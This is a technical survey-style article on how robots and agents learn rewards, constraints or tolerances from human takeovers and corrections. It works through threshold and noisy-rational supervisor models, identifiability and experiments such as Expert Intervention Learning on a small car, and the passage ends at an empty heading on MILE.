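# How assumptions about human takeovers shape the reward or constraint an agent learns

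## What a takeover records and what can be learned from it

Robots and other automated agents often work under a human supervisor who can stop them or take control, such as a safety driver in a self-driving car or a factory worker who grabs a robot arm before it drops a part. In a takeover, the supervisor stops an agent that was acting by itself or takes control from it. The correction is whatever the supervisor then does with the controls. Engineers log both and train the agent on the log, hoping it will need less supervision afterwards.

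What an agent learns from a takeover depends on what the training method assumes about why the human took over. Suppose a supervisor watches a robot arm carry a glass across a kitchen. The arm swings towards a shelf, and she grabs it and steers it wide. The log entry is the same whichever of three reasons she had. She may have thought a path near the shelf was worse than a wider one because it risks the glass. She may have thought such a path was forbidden, on this errand and any other. Or she may simply have been unwilling to tolerate it, where a calmer person would have let the arm go on.

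### States, values and the value gap

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the arm, the glass and the shelf are and how fast the arm is moving. An action *a* is what the agent does next. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing, and it gives the probability π(*a*|*s*) of each action in each state. A reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores one step, from state *s* through action *a* to the next state *s*′. The score of a whole run is the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

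G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return to expect on average if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows a given policy from then on. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out these definitions for the general case. If the agent follows the best possible policy afterwards, the Q-value carries a star, and the value gap of an action is its distance from the best one available:

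gap(*s*, *a*) = max over *a*′ of Q\*(*s*, *a*′) − Q\*(*s*, *a*)

The best action has a gap of 0, and the gap grows as the action gets worse. Some methods instead measure the gap from the action the supervisor would have taken, which gives the same value only if that action is the best one.

An invented example, used again later, illustrates this with numbers. The arm has to carry the glass past the shelf and can do so in five ways.

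| Option | What the arm does | Value | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes carefully | 10 | 0 |
| B | passes carefully but slowly | 9 | 1 |
| C | passes fast and close to the shelf | 6 | 4 |
| D | hits the shelf | 2 | 8 |
| E | stays put | 0 | 10 |

Each option counts as one action from the same starting state. The supervisor's tolerance, the largest value gap she accepts without taking over, is 3.5. The agent has access only to the log, not to these numbers. A collision ranks above standing still because the values measure only how well the job is done, and the glass may still arrive after a collision but cannot if it never leaves.

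### Timing and correction

A takeover carries two signals, its timing and the correction that follows. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) model the supervisor with two functions, one for the probability that she takes over given the last few moments of behaviour, and one for her actions once she has control. With an emergency stop, only the first function exists. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that the agent can learn from a stop that its behaviour should not continue, but not what should replace it.

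The correction is the more familiar signal because it resembles a demonstration. Unlike a typical demonstration, though, it starts from a bad position that the agent created, and the supervisor may only want to get out of it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) therefore treats a correction as a comparison in which the person prefers the corrected path to the one the robot was about to follow, leaving open whether the corrected path is the best one.

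*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tests how much timing adds once the correction itself is known. The data came from an earlier study in which 120 people supervised a real robot arm as it put shapes into matching holes. The arm followed paths the researchers had planned in advance, some of them aimed at the wrong place, and the study recorded 7,435 runs and 3,585 corrections. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald inferred the correct target from the timing of the first correction in a run, from its motion, and from both together. At the moment a person grabbed the gripper, when only the grasp position and the first push were known, both signals together did better than either alone, provided the correction began within the first 90 per cent of the planned path. When very late corrections were included, adding timing made the estimate worse than motion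 alone. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, since people mostly let go right at the target. The researchers suspect that the task was too simple for timing to matter at that point, which seems fair but remains a conjecture.

Wang and Fitzgerald reused 876 of these corrections to train separate value functions on the two signals. One learned from the run-up to the takeover, on the hypothesis that the value of the robot's behaviour fell step by step until the person acted. The other learned from comparing the corrected path with the planned one. In the runs used to choose between models, the correction-based function located the target better, with an error of 0.07 against 0.16 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The run-up-based function better predicted when the takeover would come, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. A model that kept both functions did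 well on both tasks but was not significantly better than the stronger single function on either. These tests measured prediction, and neither study put the learned values into a robot to see whether people then took over less.

### When nobody takes over

For most of a log the supervisor does nothing, and these stretches are evidence too. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) describes a household robot that loads a dishwasher while its owner watches. The owner could step in at any moment, so not stepping in suggests that the robot's actions were good enough. In the paper's simulated experiments, takeovers made up less than 30 per cent of the record, so a method that trains only on corrections would discard the rest.

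*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can also learn from the periods when the human does not intervene. A driver monitors a self-driving rally car, grabs the wheel when the car skids towards the edge of the track, brings it back and returns control. The correction teaches the car how to recover, and the contrast between the skid and the driving that the human left alone teaches it that the middle of the track is better than the edge. The method labels the early part of the car's own driving as good enough and the last part before the takeover as bad, and it treats the driver's actions as examples to copy.

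A supervisor's restraint is weaker evidence than her approval. In the interaction model of Spencer and colleagues, she leaves the robot alone throughout the region she finds good enough, even where she would have acted differently. Korkmaz and Bıyık compare a robot that moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter with one that moves the same way towards a plastic jar. People are less likely to step in for the plastic jar because less can go wrong. The supervisor must also decide before she sees the robot's next action, so her decision depends on what she expects it to do. If stepping in takes a lot of effort, she will do it only when the stakes are high. A stretch without takeovers may therefore mean that the robot behaved well, that its mistake mattered little, or that the supervisor expected it to behave better than it did. She may also have been looking away, which the log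 would not show.

### A reward, a constraint or a copy of someone's tolerance

An agent trained on human takeovers can learn a task reward, a safety constraint, or to imitate what the person tolerates. These can be hard to tell apart while the task stays the same, because all three may keep the robot arm away from the shelf. The differences may show when the task changes, for example if the arm carries a plastic cup past the same shelf and someone is in a hurry.

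A task reward scores how well the agent does the job, including differences between acceptable ways of doing it. An agent that has learned the right reward can recalculate the score of each option. A knock now lowers the score only a little and a delay lowers it more, so the fast, close pass may well score highest. The same reward would also lead the agent to prefer option A to option B with the glass, even if no supervisor ever stopped either.

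A safety constraint limits the permitted states or actions and is meant to hold whatever the task. If the arm has learned to keep its distance from the shelf as a safety constraint, it also does so with the cup, whether or not there is a hurry. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a speed limit, which is the same for every vehicle, so one agent can learn it and others with different bodies or rewards can use it. A constraint does not rank the behaviour it permits, so the arm could satisfy this one by staying put.

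An agent that imitates the supervisor's tolerance can predict when she would take over in scenes like the recorded ones. Spencer and colleagues aim for roughly this when they learn only a boundary in value between good enough and bad, ignoring differences within each side. That is sensible if the robot will keep doing the same job for the same person, but it provides no guidance for the plastic cup. The supervisor may mind the close pass less than before, and an agent that has only copied how close a pass she used to accept can't work out what she would accept now. Imitation in general has this limit. According to *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an imitator can take on a new task only if experts supply new examples of it.

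A reward can contain a penalty that looks like a constraint. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. An expert takes a path worth 1 over a path worth 2 because the second crosses an unsafe state. A learner can explain this choice with a penalty on the unsafe state of, say, 1.5, which lowers that path's value to 0.5, or with a constraint that forbids the state. The two explanations lead to different behavior if the rewards change so that the unsafe path is worth 2.5 before any penalty and the safe one 0.5. An agent that learned the penalty will then take the unsafe path, which is worth 1 after the penalty, while an agent that learned the constraint will still avoid it.

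Yue and colleagues found the same difference in four grid mazes. They raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made the agent's movements less reliable. The learned penalties then led to unsafe routes, but the learned constraints did not. Their experts gave demonstrations and never took over, but a larger reward could also outweigh a penalty learned from takeovers. The guarantee covers only constraints that allow no violation at all, and only the unsafe regions that the old and new environments share.

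### Different rewards, same takeovers

Even unlimited data on takeovers may not single out one reward, a problem known as identifiability. Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function *f* from rewards to observations. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), no amount of data can separate *R*₁ from *R*₂. For takeovers, *f* is the takeover model, an assumed rule that gives the probability of a takeover from the situation and the agent's behaviour. Which rewards a learner can tell apart therefore depends on what it assumes about the supervisor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the corresponding conclusion for people who demonstrate a task and are more likely to choose better actions but do not always choose the best. If two rewards lead to the same pattern of choices, the learner cannot separate them.

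The simplest case is a change of scale. If we double every value in the glass example and double the tolerance to 7, a supervisor who steps in when a gap exceeds her tolerance still stops exactly the same options.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward of every step, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over a whole run, the additions cancel because each step subtracts what the previous step added, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every action available in a state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the value gaps don't change. If takeovers depend only on value gaps, they cannot reveal Φ.

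Ambiguity about the reward often doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues call it harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome for the intended use. Rescaling and potential shaping don't change which policy is best, in this kitchen or any other.

A third, more troublesome kind of ambiguity arises when an action can have several outcomes, because reward can shift from one outcome to another without changing the average. Suppose a quick pass clears the shelf nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a knock. A reward of 1 for clearing it and −9 for a knock averages 0, and so does a reward of 0 for both. If the supervisor judges the pass by its average, her takeovers will be identical under the two rewards. If someone then moves the shelf so that the same pass ends in a knock half the time, the first reward averages −4 but the second still averages 0, so an agent that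 learned the second has no reason to slow down. Researchers have had similar trouble in practice. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reports that many earlier methods ignored the ambiguity, which became a problem when people used a recovered reward in a new environment.

### Three assumptions about the supervisor

Which rewards a log can distinguish depends on the takeover model, so the choice of model comes before any question about data. In the threshold model, a form of which Spencer and colleagues use, the supervisor takes over whenever a value or a value gap crosses a fixed limit. In the noisy-rational model, which Korkmaz and Bıyık build on, a takeover becomes more likely as the value gap grows but is never certain. The third approach, takeover avoidance, assumes nothing about the supervisor's values and trains the agent to make takeovers rare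 by penalising each one. Pronovost and colleagues analyse what this approach leaves undecided.

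## The threshold model: takeovers as limits on value

The fixed limit in the threshold model can apply to either of two quantities. In the absolute form, the supervisor takes over when the value of the agent's action falls below a bar *b*:

takeover if Q(*s*, *a*) < *b*

In the relative form, she takes over when the value gap exceeds her tolerance τ:

takeover if gap(*s*, *a*) > τ

In the glass example, the two forms agree. The best option is worth 10, so a tolerance of 3.5 is equivalent to a bar of 6.5, and either way the supervisor allows A and B and stops C, D and E. The forms can disagree when the best option is worth more or less than 10. Suppose the glass has half slipped out of the gripper and the four remaining options are worth 3, 2, 2 and 1. All four are below 6.5, so a supervisor with that bar takes over whatever the arm does. A supervisor with a tolerance of 3.5 never takes over,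 because even the worst option is only 2 below the best. If instead the best option is worth 20 and the arm chooses one worth 12, the supervisor with the bar allows it, but the one with the tolerance takes over because the gap is 8.

Under the absolute form, a takeover may only mean that the situation is bad whatever the agent does next, while under the relative form it always means that the agent had a better action available. Potential shaping doesn't change the gaps in value between actions in a state, so a learner cannot detect it from relative takeovers. But it can push a whole state below a fixed threshold, so absolute takeovers do provide information about how good one state is compared with another. If an engineer assumes the relative form when the supervisor actually uses a fixed threshold, training will attribute takeovers to the arm's latest action even in states where no action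 would have satisfied her.

Spencer and colleagues use a bar, while *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) simulates a supervisor who takes over with a fixed probability, such as 0.95, once the gap is too large. In both forms, the supervisor decides from a single moment, but people may not decide this way. In recordings of people supervising a simulated robot, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the value of the robot's action relative to the best one was nearly the same whether or not the person took over. A recent machine supervisor, *UniIntervene* (2026), instead applies its threshold to a score based on the recent trend in value.

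### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues first described Expert Intervention Learning, which builds on the absolute form, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). Their 2021 article adds proofs and a further experiment. The method learns a cost, *C*(*s*, *a*), and the robot always picks the action with the lowest cost. A limit *B* separates good-enough actions from bad ones. Each part of the log puts a constraint on the cost, and training penalises each violation in proportion to its size.

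| Part of the log | Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the supervisor left alone | C(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, C(s, a) − B) |
| Last steps before a takeover | C(s, a) > B | max(0, B − C(s, a)) |
| The supervisor's own actions | C(s, a) < C(s, a′) for every other action a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, C(s, a) − C(s, a′)) |

If *B* is 0 and the score assigns an untouched action a cost of 0.4, the penalty is 0.4. The total loss is the sum of the first two penalties and λ times the third. The first two depend only on when the human takes over, and the third depends only on the correction. In the driving experiments, *B* was 0 and λ was 1.

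The method requires choosing how many steps before a takeover to label as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15, or about three metres of driving, because their car planned 15 steps ahead and usually planned its way into a bad state over roughly that distance. The method can also label the start of a correction as bad, since the car is still in trouble when the driver takes the wheel, but they found this unnecessary with a skilled driver.

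Spencer and colleagues write the score as *Q*, but note that it is not a Q-value in the usual sense. The method has no reward, so nothing requires the cost of an action to equal an immediate cost plus the costs that follow. The score therefore cannot be used directly as a task reward.

The training data also depend on the learner. As the car improves, it reaches places that earlier versions never reached, and a score that fits the old data may fail there. The method therefore works in rounds. In each round, the car drives with its current score until the run ends or the driver takes over. The method then labels the new steps, adds them to the data from earlier rounds, and chooses the score with the lowest total loss over all rounds. This rule for choosing the score is called Follow-the-Leader.

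The theory compares the rounds with the best single score that anyone could have chosen with hindsight. If θᵢ stands for the parameters of the score in round *i* and ℓᵢ for the loss on the data from that round, the average regret after *N* rounds is

regret = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θᵢ) − min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

A method is "no-regret" if this quantity shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one of the *N* scores then does nearly as well as the hindsight score, even on the situations that its own driving produces, with a loss of at most the hindsight loss plus the regret. This follows because the best round's loss cannot exceed the average loss, which by definition equals the hindsight loss plus the regret.

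This bounds the loss, not the number of takeovers. The penalties in the table contain no safety margin, so a score that equals *B* everywhere has zero loss even though it separates nothing. The article's fast rate for Follow-the-Leader, with regret falling roughly as 1/*N*, also requires strongly convex losses, which these penalties are not unless training adds another term. The case that the method works in practice therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

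### Tests on a small car

Spencer and colleagues ran a one-tenth-scale car, in simulation and in reality, on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn of a rectangular track. At each step the car chose among 64 short movements. Its cost function was a weighted sum of four features (leaving the track boundary, curvature, distance to the nearest obstacle and distance to the reference path) plus a constant. Every method started from the same very bad weights and one complete example run. Each round of driving lasted 50 to 70 steps.

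They compared three other ways of learning from an expert. In behavioural cloning, the expert drives all the time and the learner copies. In DAgger, the learner drives and the expert gives the right action for every state the learner visits. In HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when she chooses, and the learner trains only on the stretches she drove.

In simulation, an expert with hand-tuned weights took over whenever the cost of the car's action exceeded a limit. Expert Intervention Learning reached the lowest error on both stretches for a given amount of either expert driving or total driving. Spencer and colleagues also varied the expert's limit and got poor results at both extremes. A very strict expert drove so much that the car seldom made an instructive mistake, while a very lax one hardly ever corrected the car.

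On the real car, a human driver told to be as consistent as possible supervised the right turn. The first two columns below give the number of steps before the car reliably avoided collisions. The other two describe its driving after 24 rounds. Jerkiness measures how abruptly the steering changed.

| Method | Steps driven by the expert | Steps in total | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
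| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Behavioural cloning | not reached by 1,680 | not reached by 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Spencer and colleagues call this a clear gain from learning when the human does and doesn't step in, but the results look more mixed. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as many steps and ended up slightly farther from obstacles. However, its steering was much worse, and the car weaved through the turn. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, whereas their method also learned from smooth driving in which the human did not intervene. That explanation is plausible, but the test involved only one driver and one turn.

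The last column also fits the idea that the car learned what the driver would tolerate. She kept an average of 0.675 metres from obstacles when she drove, while the car trained on her takeovers averaged 0.396 metres. Another experiment replaced her with a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking images of a racing game. Expert Intervention Learning improved quickly at first and then stopped, because the labels were inconsistent with one another.

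### What the inequalities leave open

Leave the corrections aside for a moment and suppose the log covers many runs of all five options with the glass. The supervisor always allowed A and B and always stopped C, D and E. Under the absolute form, the learner can conclude only that

Q(A) ≥ b and Q(B) ≥ b

Q(C) < b, Q(D) < b and Q(E) < b

These inequalities place A and B above C, D and E, which settles six of the ten possible comparisons. The learner cannot rank A against B or put C, D and E in order. The second set of values below would have led to the same takeovers, whether the supervisor used a bar of 6.5 or a tolerance of 3.5.

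| Option | Actual value | Another value that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A, careful pass | 10 | 7 |
| B, careful but slow pass | 9 | 10 |
| C, fast and close pass | 6 | 0 |
| D, hits the shelf | 2 | 6 |
| E, stays put | 0 | 3 |

While all five options remain available, an arm with the second set of values will mistakenly choose B, but it will lose only one point and never trigger a takeover. If someone then blocks the wide route, so that only C, D and E remain, the same arm will drive the glass into the shelf. More runs of the old job would not have prevented this, because each would only repeat an inequality the learner already has.

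One might hope that the values at least have to come from some reward, and that this narrows the choice. It doesn't. Take any table of values that satisfies the inequalities and define

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (the average of max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) over the possible next states s′)

With this reward, the optimal values are exactly the ones in the table. Every table that fits the takeovers therefore corresponds to a reward that also fits them, unless the learner has other information about the reward.

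Neither a bar nor a tolerance fixes the scale of the reward, because multiplying the values and the limit by the same positive number leaves every comparison between them unchanged. A supervisor who cares a lot about the job and tolerates large losses will produce the same log as one who cares little and tolerates only small losses. In Expert Intervention Learning, where *B* is 0, an engineer could double all the weights in the score without changing any of the constraints or the car's choices. To fix the scale, the engineer needs an outside measurement, such as knowing that the supervisor will accept a delay of at most ten seconds.

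The learner can infer more if it assumes a shape for the value function. Suppose the value of a pass depends only on its clearance from the shelf and the time it takes, with a constant weight on each. The learner then finds that a pass with 10 centimetres of clearance that takes 4 seconds is exactly at the supervisor's limit, and so is one with 15 centimetres that takes 6 seconds. Both passes have the same value, so 5 extra centimetres must make up for 2 extra seconds. With that ratio, the learner can rank any two passes, including two that the supervisor would never stop.

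The ranking is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Clearance may stop mattering beyond 20 centimetres, but you couldn't tell from the log, because the supervisor doesn't take over on any of those passes. The small car relied on a similar assumption, since a weighted sum of features decided which of several acceptable movements it made. Without such an assumption, the timing of takeovers can be used to identify which behaviours are good enough, but not to rank them.

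Spencer and colleagues accept this limit in exchange for needing little supervision. They argue that a learner would have to ask the expert everywhere to learn the best action everywhere, but it can find the edge of the good-enough set quickly.

### What corrections add

A correction can settle some of the open comparisons. If the supervisor stops option C, returns the arm to its starting point and then makes it pass carefully at normal speed, she has demonstrated option A. Under the third constraint, A must now have a higher value than every alternative, including B. The constraints still don't determine how much better A is, or which of C, D and E is worst. The correction also identifies the best action only in a state where the supervisor had control.

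The constraint also assumes that the supervisor's action was the best one. If she merely pulls the arm away from the shelf, training will treat a hurried escape as the ideal movement. Her timing can still be informative, since a person may recognise a bad path without knowing the best alternative.

A small example by Spencer and colleagues shows why corrections cannot replace the timing of takeovers as a training signal. A robot can go left or right at the start. If it goes left, it enters a bad state, where the expert always takes over and demonstrates another left turn. A robot that goes left and then copies her recovery perfectly has no error on the corrections, although every run leads to a takeover. A robot that goes right never needs her and also has no error. Training on corrections alone therefore does not favor the second robot, but the penalties for timing do, because they count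 two violations against the first robot and none against the second.

### Limits on actions instead of values

A supervisor can also set a limit on how much the agent's action differs from her own, without estimating the effect of that difference. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) measures the distance between the steering angle the learner chooses and a reference angle, and trains a second model to predict when the learner is no longer trustworthy. A later system, LazyDAgger, uses a higher and a lower threshold so that control switches less often, as *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes.

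A fixed limit on distance is a problem because the same deviation can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. *DropoutDAgger* (2017) points out that such a limit is too strict far from danger and too lax close to it. For example, half a turn of the wheel may do no harm in an empty car park but send a car off a mountain road.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compare the two kinds of limit mathematically. Their supervisor is a machine, a fixed "teacher" policy that watches a "student" policy learn. Under the action-based rule, the teacher takes over when the student is unlikely to choose the actions that the teacher would choose. Under the value-based rule, it takes over when

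V(s) − (the average of Q(s, a) over the student's actions) > ε

where both V and Q are the teacher's own estimates and V(*s*) is the value of letting the teacher act. This is the relative form with the gap measured from the teacher's behaviour instead of the best possible action. A poor teacher will thus accept a student who does better than it does.

The guarantee for the value-based rule follows in a few lines. The difference in return between the shared driving and the teacher driving alone equals the discounted sum of what each step gains or loses by the teacher's estimate. A step under the teacher's control loses nothing on average. A step that the teacher leaves to the student loses at most ε, or the teacher would have taken over. In the worst case the student loses ε at every step, which adds up to ε + γε + γ²ε + …, so

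return of shared driving ≥ return of teacher − ε/(1 − γ)

This limits how much worse the shared driving can be than the teacher's, but not how much better. The action-based rule limits both. If the probabilities that the student and teacher policies give to each action differ by at most *d* in total, their returns differ by at most *d* · R_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward.

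With γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and its square is 10,000. Xue and colleagues take this to mean that the value-based rule has a stronger guarantee. The comparison is inexact because ε limits a loss in long-term value, while *d* limits a difference in behaviour. The extra factor of 100 arises because a different action may lose up to the whole future reward. Even the value-based guarantee is loose in practice. In their driving experiments, ε was 1.2, which allows a loss of 120 points, while reaching the destination earned only 20.

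Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, prove a related result that explains why the rules differ. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the value gap between expert and learner is at most the difference in their action probabilities times the number of steps left. Similar behaviour therefore guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when their behaviour differs. For example, passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right changes the action completely, but may do so without reducing value.

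Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a slow car ahead, which the student tries to overtake and the teacher would follow. Under the action-based rule, the teacher takes over every time, so the student never completes the manoeuvre. The value-based rule lets the student start overtaking as long as the teacher's estimate of the return is high enough. That estimate assumes that the teacher will drive after the student's next action, so it could undervalue a plan that yields a high return only if the student finishes it.

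Xue and colleagues tested the rules in a driving simulator with 100 training scenes and 50 new ones, using teachers of high, medium and low skill. With the value-based rule, the student reached a similar level of performance within 200,000 steps whichever teacher it had, and it outperformed the weaker teachers. Under an earlier method with an action-based rule, the medium- and low-skill teachers limited the student's performance, and takeovers stayed frequent. The two methods differ in other ways, but Xue and colleagues' method also performed poorly when they gave it the action-based rule. The earlier method did best in a simple pendulum task with one control, where a slight adjustment to the teacher's action was enough.

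These experiments compare rules for producing good training data. They don't test whether a learner can infer a reward from takeovers, because the student received the true reward and the teacher needed it to estimate values. People also may not apply such a rule reliably. Liu and colleagues had a person drive in the same simulator and compared their own method, which uses a computed threshold to decide when the expert takes over, with HG-DAgger, which leaves that decision to the person. HG-DAgger used more of the person's driving than their method did, and performed only slightly better than behavioural cloning.

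If a learner has no access to the reward, the type of limit affects what it can infer from the log. If the supervisor takes over based on differences in value, an uninterrupted overtaking manoeuvre is evidence that overtaking is good enough. If she takes over based on differences in behaviour, her takeovers show how far the agent may depart from her own way of driving, regardless of the reward. A learner that wrongly assumed she was judging value would conclude that overtaking is a bad idea, when it had only observed that she prefers to stay in her lane.

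## The noisy-rational model: takeover rates as graded evidence of reward

People don't apply a threshold consistently. If the arm makes the same fast, close pass ten times, a supervisor may stop it six times and let it continue four times, perhaps because she stood at a different angle or reacted more slowly. Under the threshold model, some of those decisions are mistakes. The noisy-rational model assumes that she steps in more often the worse the pass is, so the takeover rate is evidence of how large the value gap is.

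One way to build such a model is to add an error to the threshold. Suppose the supervisor misjudges each gap by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *w*, and takes over when the gap she perceives exceeds her tolerance τ. The probability of a takeover is then

P(takeover) = F((gap − τ)/w)

where F(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This is a probit model. The rate is one half when the gap equals the tolerance, and the noise width *w* determines how steeply it rises around that point.

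The other common choice is the Boltzmann rule, which covers any number of options:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (sum over a′ of exp(βQ(s, a′)))

The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks better options. When β is 0 she picks at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the best. With two options, the probability that she picks a given one depends only on β times the difference in value, and it follows an S-shaped logistic curve that looks much like the probit curve. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the Boltzmann rule as the most random of all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount. It therefore builds in the fewest further assumptions about the person.

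### From rates back to gaps

In the glass example, let the tolerance stay at 3.5 and the noise width be 2. The probit model then gives these rates.

| Option | Value gap | (gap − 3.5)/2 | Takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful pass | 0 | −1.75 | 0.040 |
| B, careful but slow pass | 1 | −1.25 | 0.106 |
| C, fast and close pass | 4 | 0.25 | 0.599 |
| D, hits the shelf | 8 | 2.25 | 0.988 |
| E, stays put | 10 | 3.25 | 0.999 |

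A learner that knows the tolerance and the noise width can read the table from right to left:

gap = τ + w · F⁻¹(rate)

For option C, F⁻¹(0.599) is 0.25, so the gap is 3.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 4. The same calculation gives gaps of 0, 1, 8 and 10 for the other options. A sharp threshold would have given rates of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which show neither the advantage of A over B nor the order of C, D and E. An arm that has recovered the gaps will therefore choose the close pass over hitting the shelf if someone blocks the wide route.

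A learner that doesn't know the tolerance or the noise width can still recover the third column of the table. The value in that column rises by 0.5 from A to B and by 2 from A to C, so if A is the best option, C's gap is four times B's. A's entry then shows that the tolerance is 1.75 noise widths, which leaves the learner without only the unit of measurement.

All of this assumes exact rates, which would take unlimited data. If the log holds 100 runs of each option and the learner knows the tolerance and the noise width, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.25 for C, 0.45 for A and 0.7 for D. The difference of 1 between A and B has a standard error of almost 0.6, so 100 runs of each may not be enough to tell them apart. The supervisor has a 94 per cent chance of stopping all 100 runs of E, in which case the observed rate of exactly 1 fits any sufficiently large gap. Takeover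 rates measure gaps best near the supervisor's tolerance and poorly for behaviour that she almost always or almost never stops.

The amount of noise also matters. With a noise width of 0.2, every rate is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, so the learner can infer little more than it could from a threshold. With a width of 20, the rates all lie between 0.43 and 0.63, and the learner would need about 5,000 runs each of A and B before their rates differed by two standard errors.

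### Why a perfectly consistent judge reveals less

Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons, in which a person says which of two runs is better. If her answers contain no noise, unlimited data reveal only the order of the runs, but if she follows the Boltzmann rule, her answers also reveal how far apart the runs' values are, because she makes more mistakes when the values are close.

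*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which knowing the order of the outcomes is not enough to choose the best action. A safe action has a reward of 0, and a risky one leads with equal probability to a prize or to a loss of 10. A consistent judge who compares the outcomes will prefer the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the prize is 5 or 20. But the gamble is only worth taking if the prize exceeds 10. If the judge instead follows the Boltzmann rule with β at 0.1, she will prefer the prize to the safe outcome 62 per cent of the time when it is worth 5 and 88 per cent of the time when it is worth 20. The learner can therefore use her inconsistency to work out whether to gamble.

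According to *Human irrationality* (2021), a person with systematic biases can also convey more about a reward than a perfectly rational person, provided the robot models those biases correctly.

The proviso also applies to random noise. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal sizes in this way. In the glass example, a logistic curve with the same midpoint and steepness as the probit curve converts the rate for C back into a gap of 4.0, but converts the rate for D into 9.0 instead of 8. The two curves differ mostly at the extremes, where there is also the least data.

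### Stops and corrections as choices

What a takeover implies about reward depends on what else the supervisor could have done. Jeon and colleagues build a general method on this idea. The engineer lists the supervisor's options, including doing nothing, and translates each into a path for the robot. The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of her choice under any candidate reward, which the robot uses to update its beliefs about the reward.

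For an emergency stop, there are two options. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot completes its planned path. If she presses the button, the robot follows the path up to that moment and stays where it is. The probability of a stop is therefore

P(stop) = exp(β · reward of stopping) / (exp(β · reward of stopping) + exp(β · reward of continuing))

In the glass example, stopping the arm before it reaches the shelf amounts to option E, worth 0, while hitting the shelf is worth 2. With β at 1, a supervisor who has only a stop button would therefore press it before a collision 12 per cent of the time. A supervisor who could take the controls and carry out the careful pass herself would compare the collision with a value of 10, which is why she almost always takes over in the table above. An engineer who treats stops as corrections will therefore misjudge the values. Jeon and colleagues note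 that nobody observes the options a person had in mind, so the assumed list may be wrong.

For a physical correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given. Jeon and colleagues translate a push into a path by smoothly bending the robot's planned path through the new position, keeping its start and end fixed. The robot then infers that the bent path is probably better than the paths other pushes would have produced. A more cautious version compares the bent path only with the robot's original one.

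As β grows without limit, the probabilities become inequalities that require the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative. Expert Intervention Learning imposes such an inequality by requiring the supervisor's action to have the lowest cost. Under the probabilistic form, a single poor correction makes the true reward less likely but does not rule it out. This form also lets a learner combine stops and corrections by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent given the reward.

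In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) infer an explicit reward from stops. Their supervisor sees the planned path and chooses the step at which the run should end, with a probability proportional to exp(β · the reward collected so far). If the first two steps earn 1 each and the third loses 5, the totals after each step are 1, 2 and −3. With β at 1, the supervisor stops after the first step 27 per cent of the time, after the second 73 per cent and after the third 0.5 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio of each probability to the one before it here gives the reward of the later step, so the second step's reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Only the first step's reward remains unknown, because every option includes it.

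The researchers tested this in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colour of each cell. They first estimated β from feedback on known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were very noisy, estimating β worked much better than setting it to 1 and almost as well as knowing its true value. Seven people took part in a separate study, but they gave only demonstrations and comparisons, so the model of stopping was not tested on humans. That model also makes the strong assumption that supervisors see the whole path in advance, which few do.

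### How MILE models a takeover

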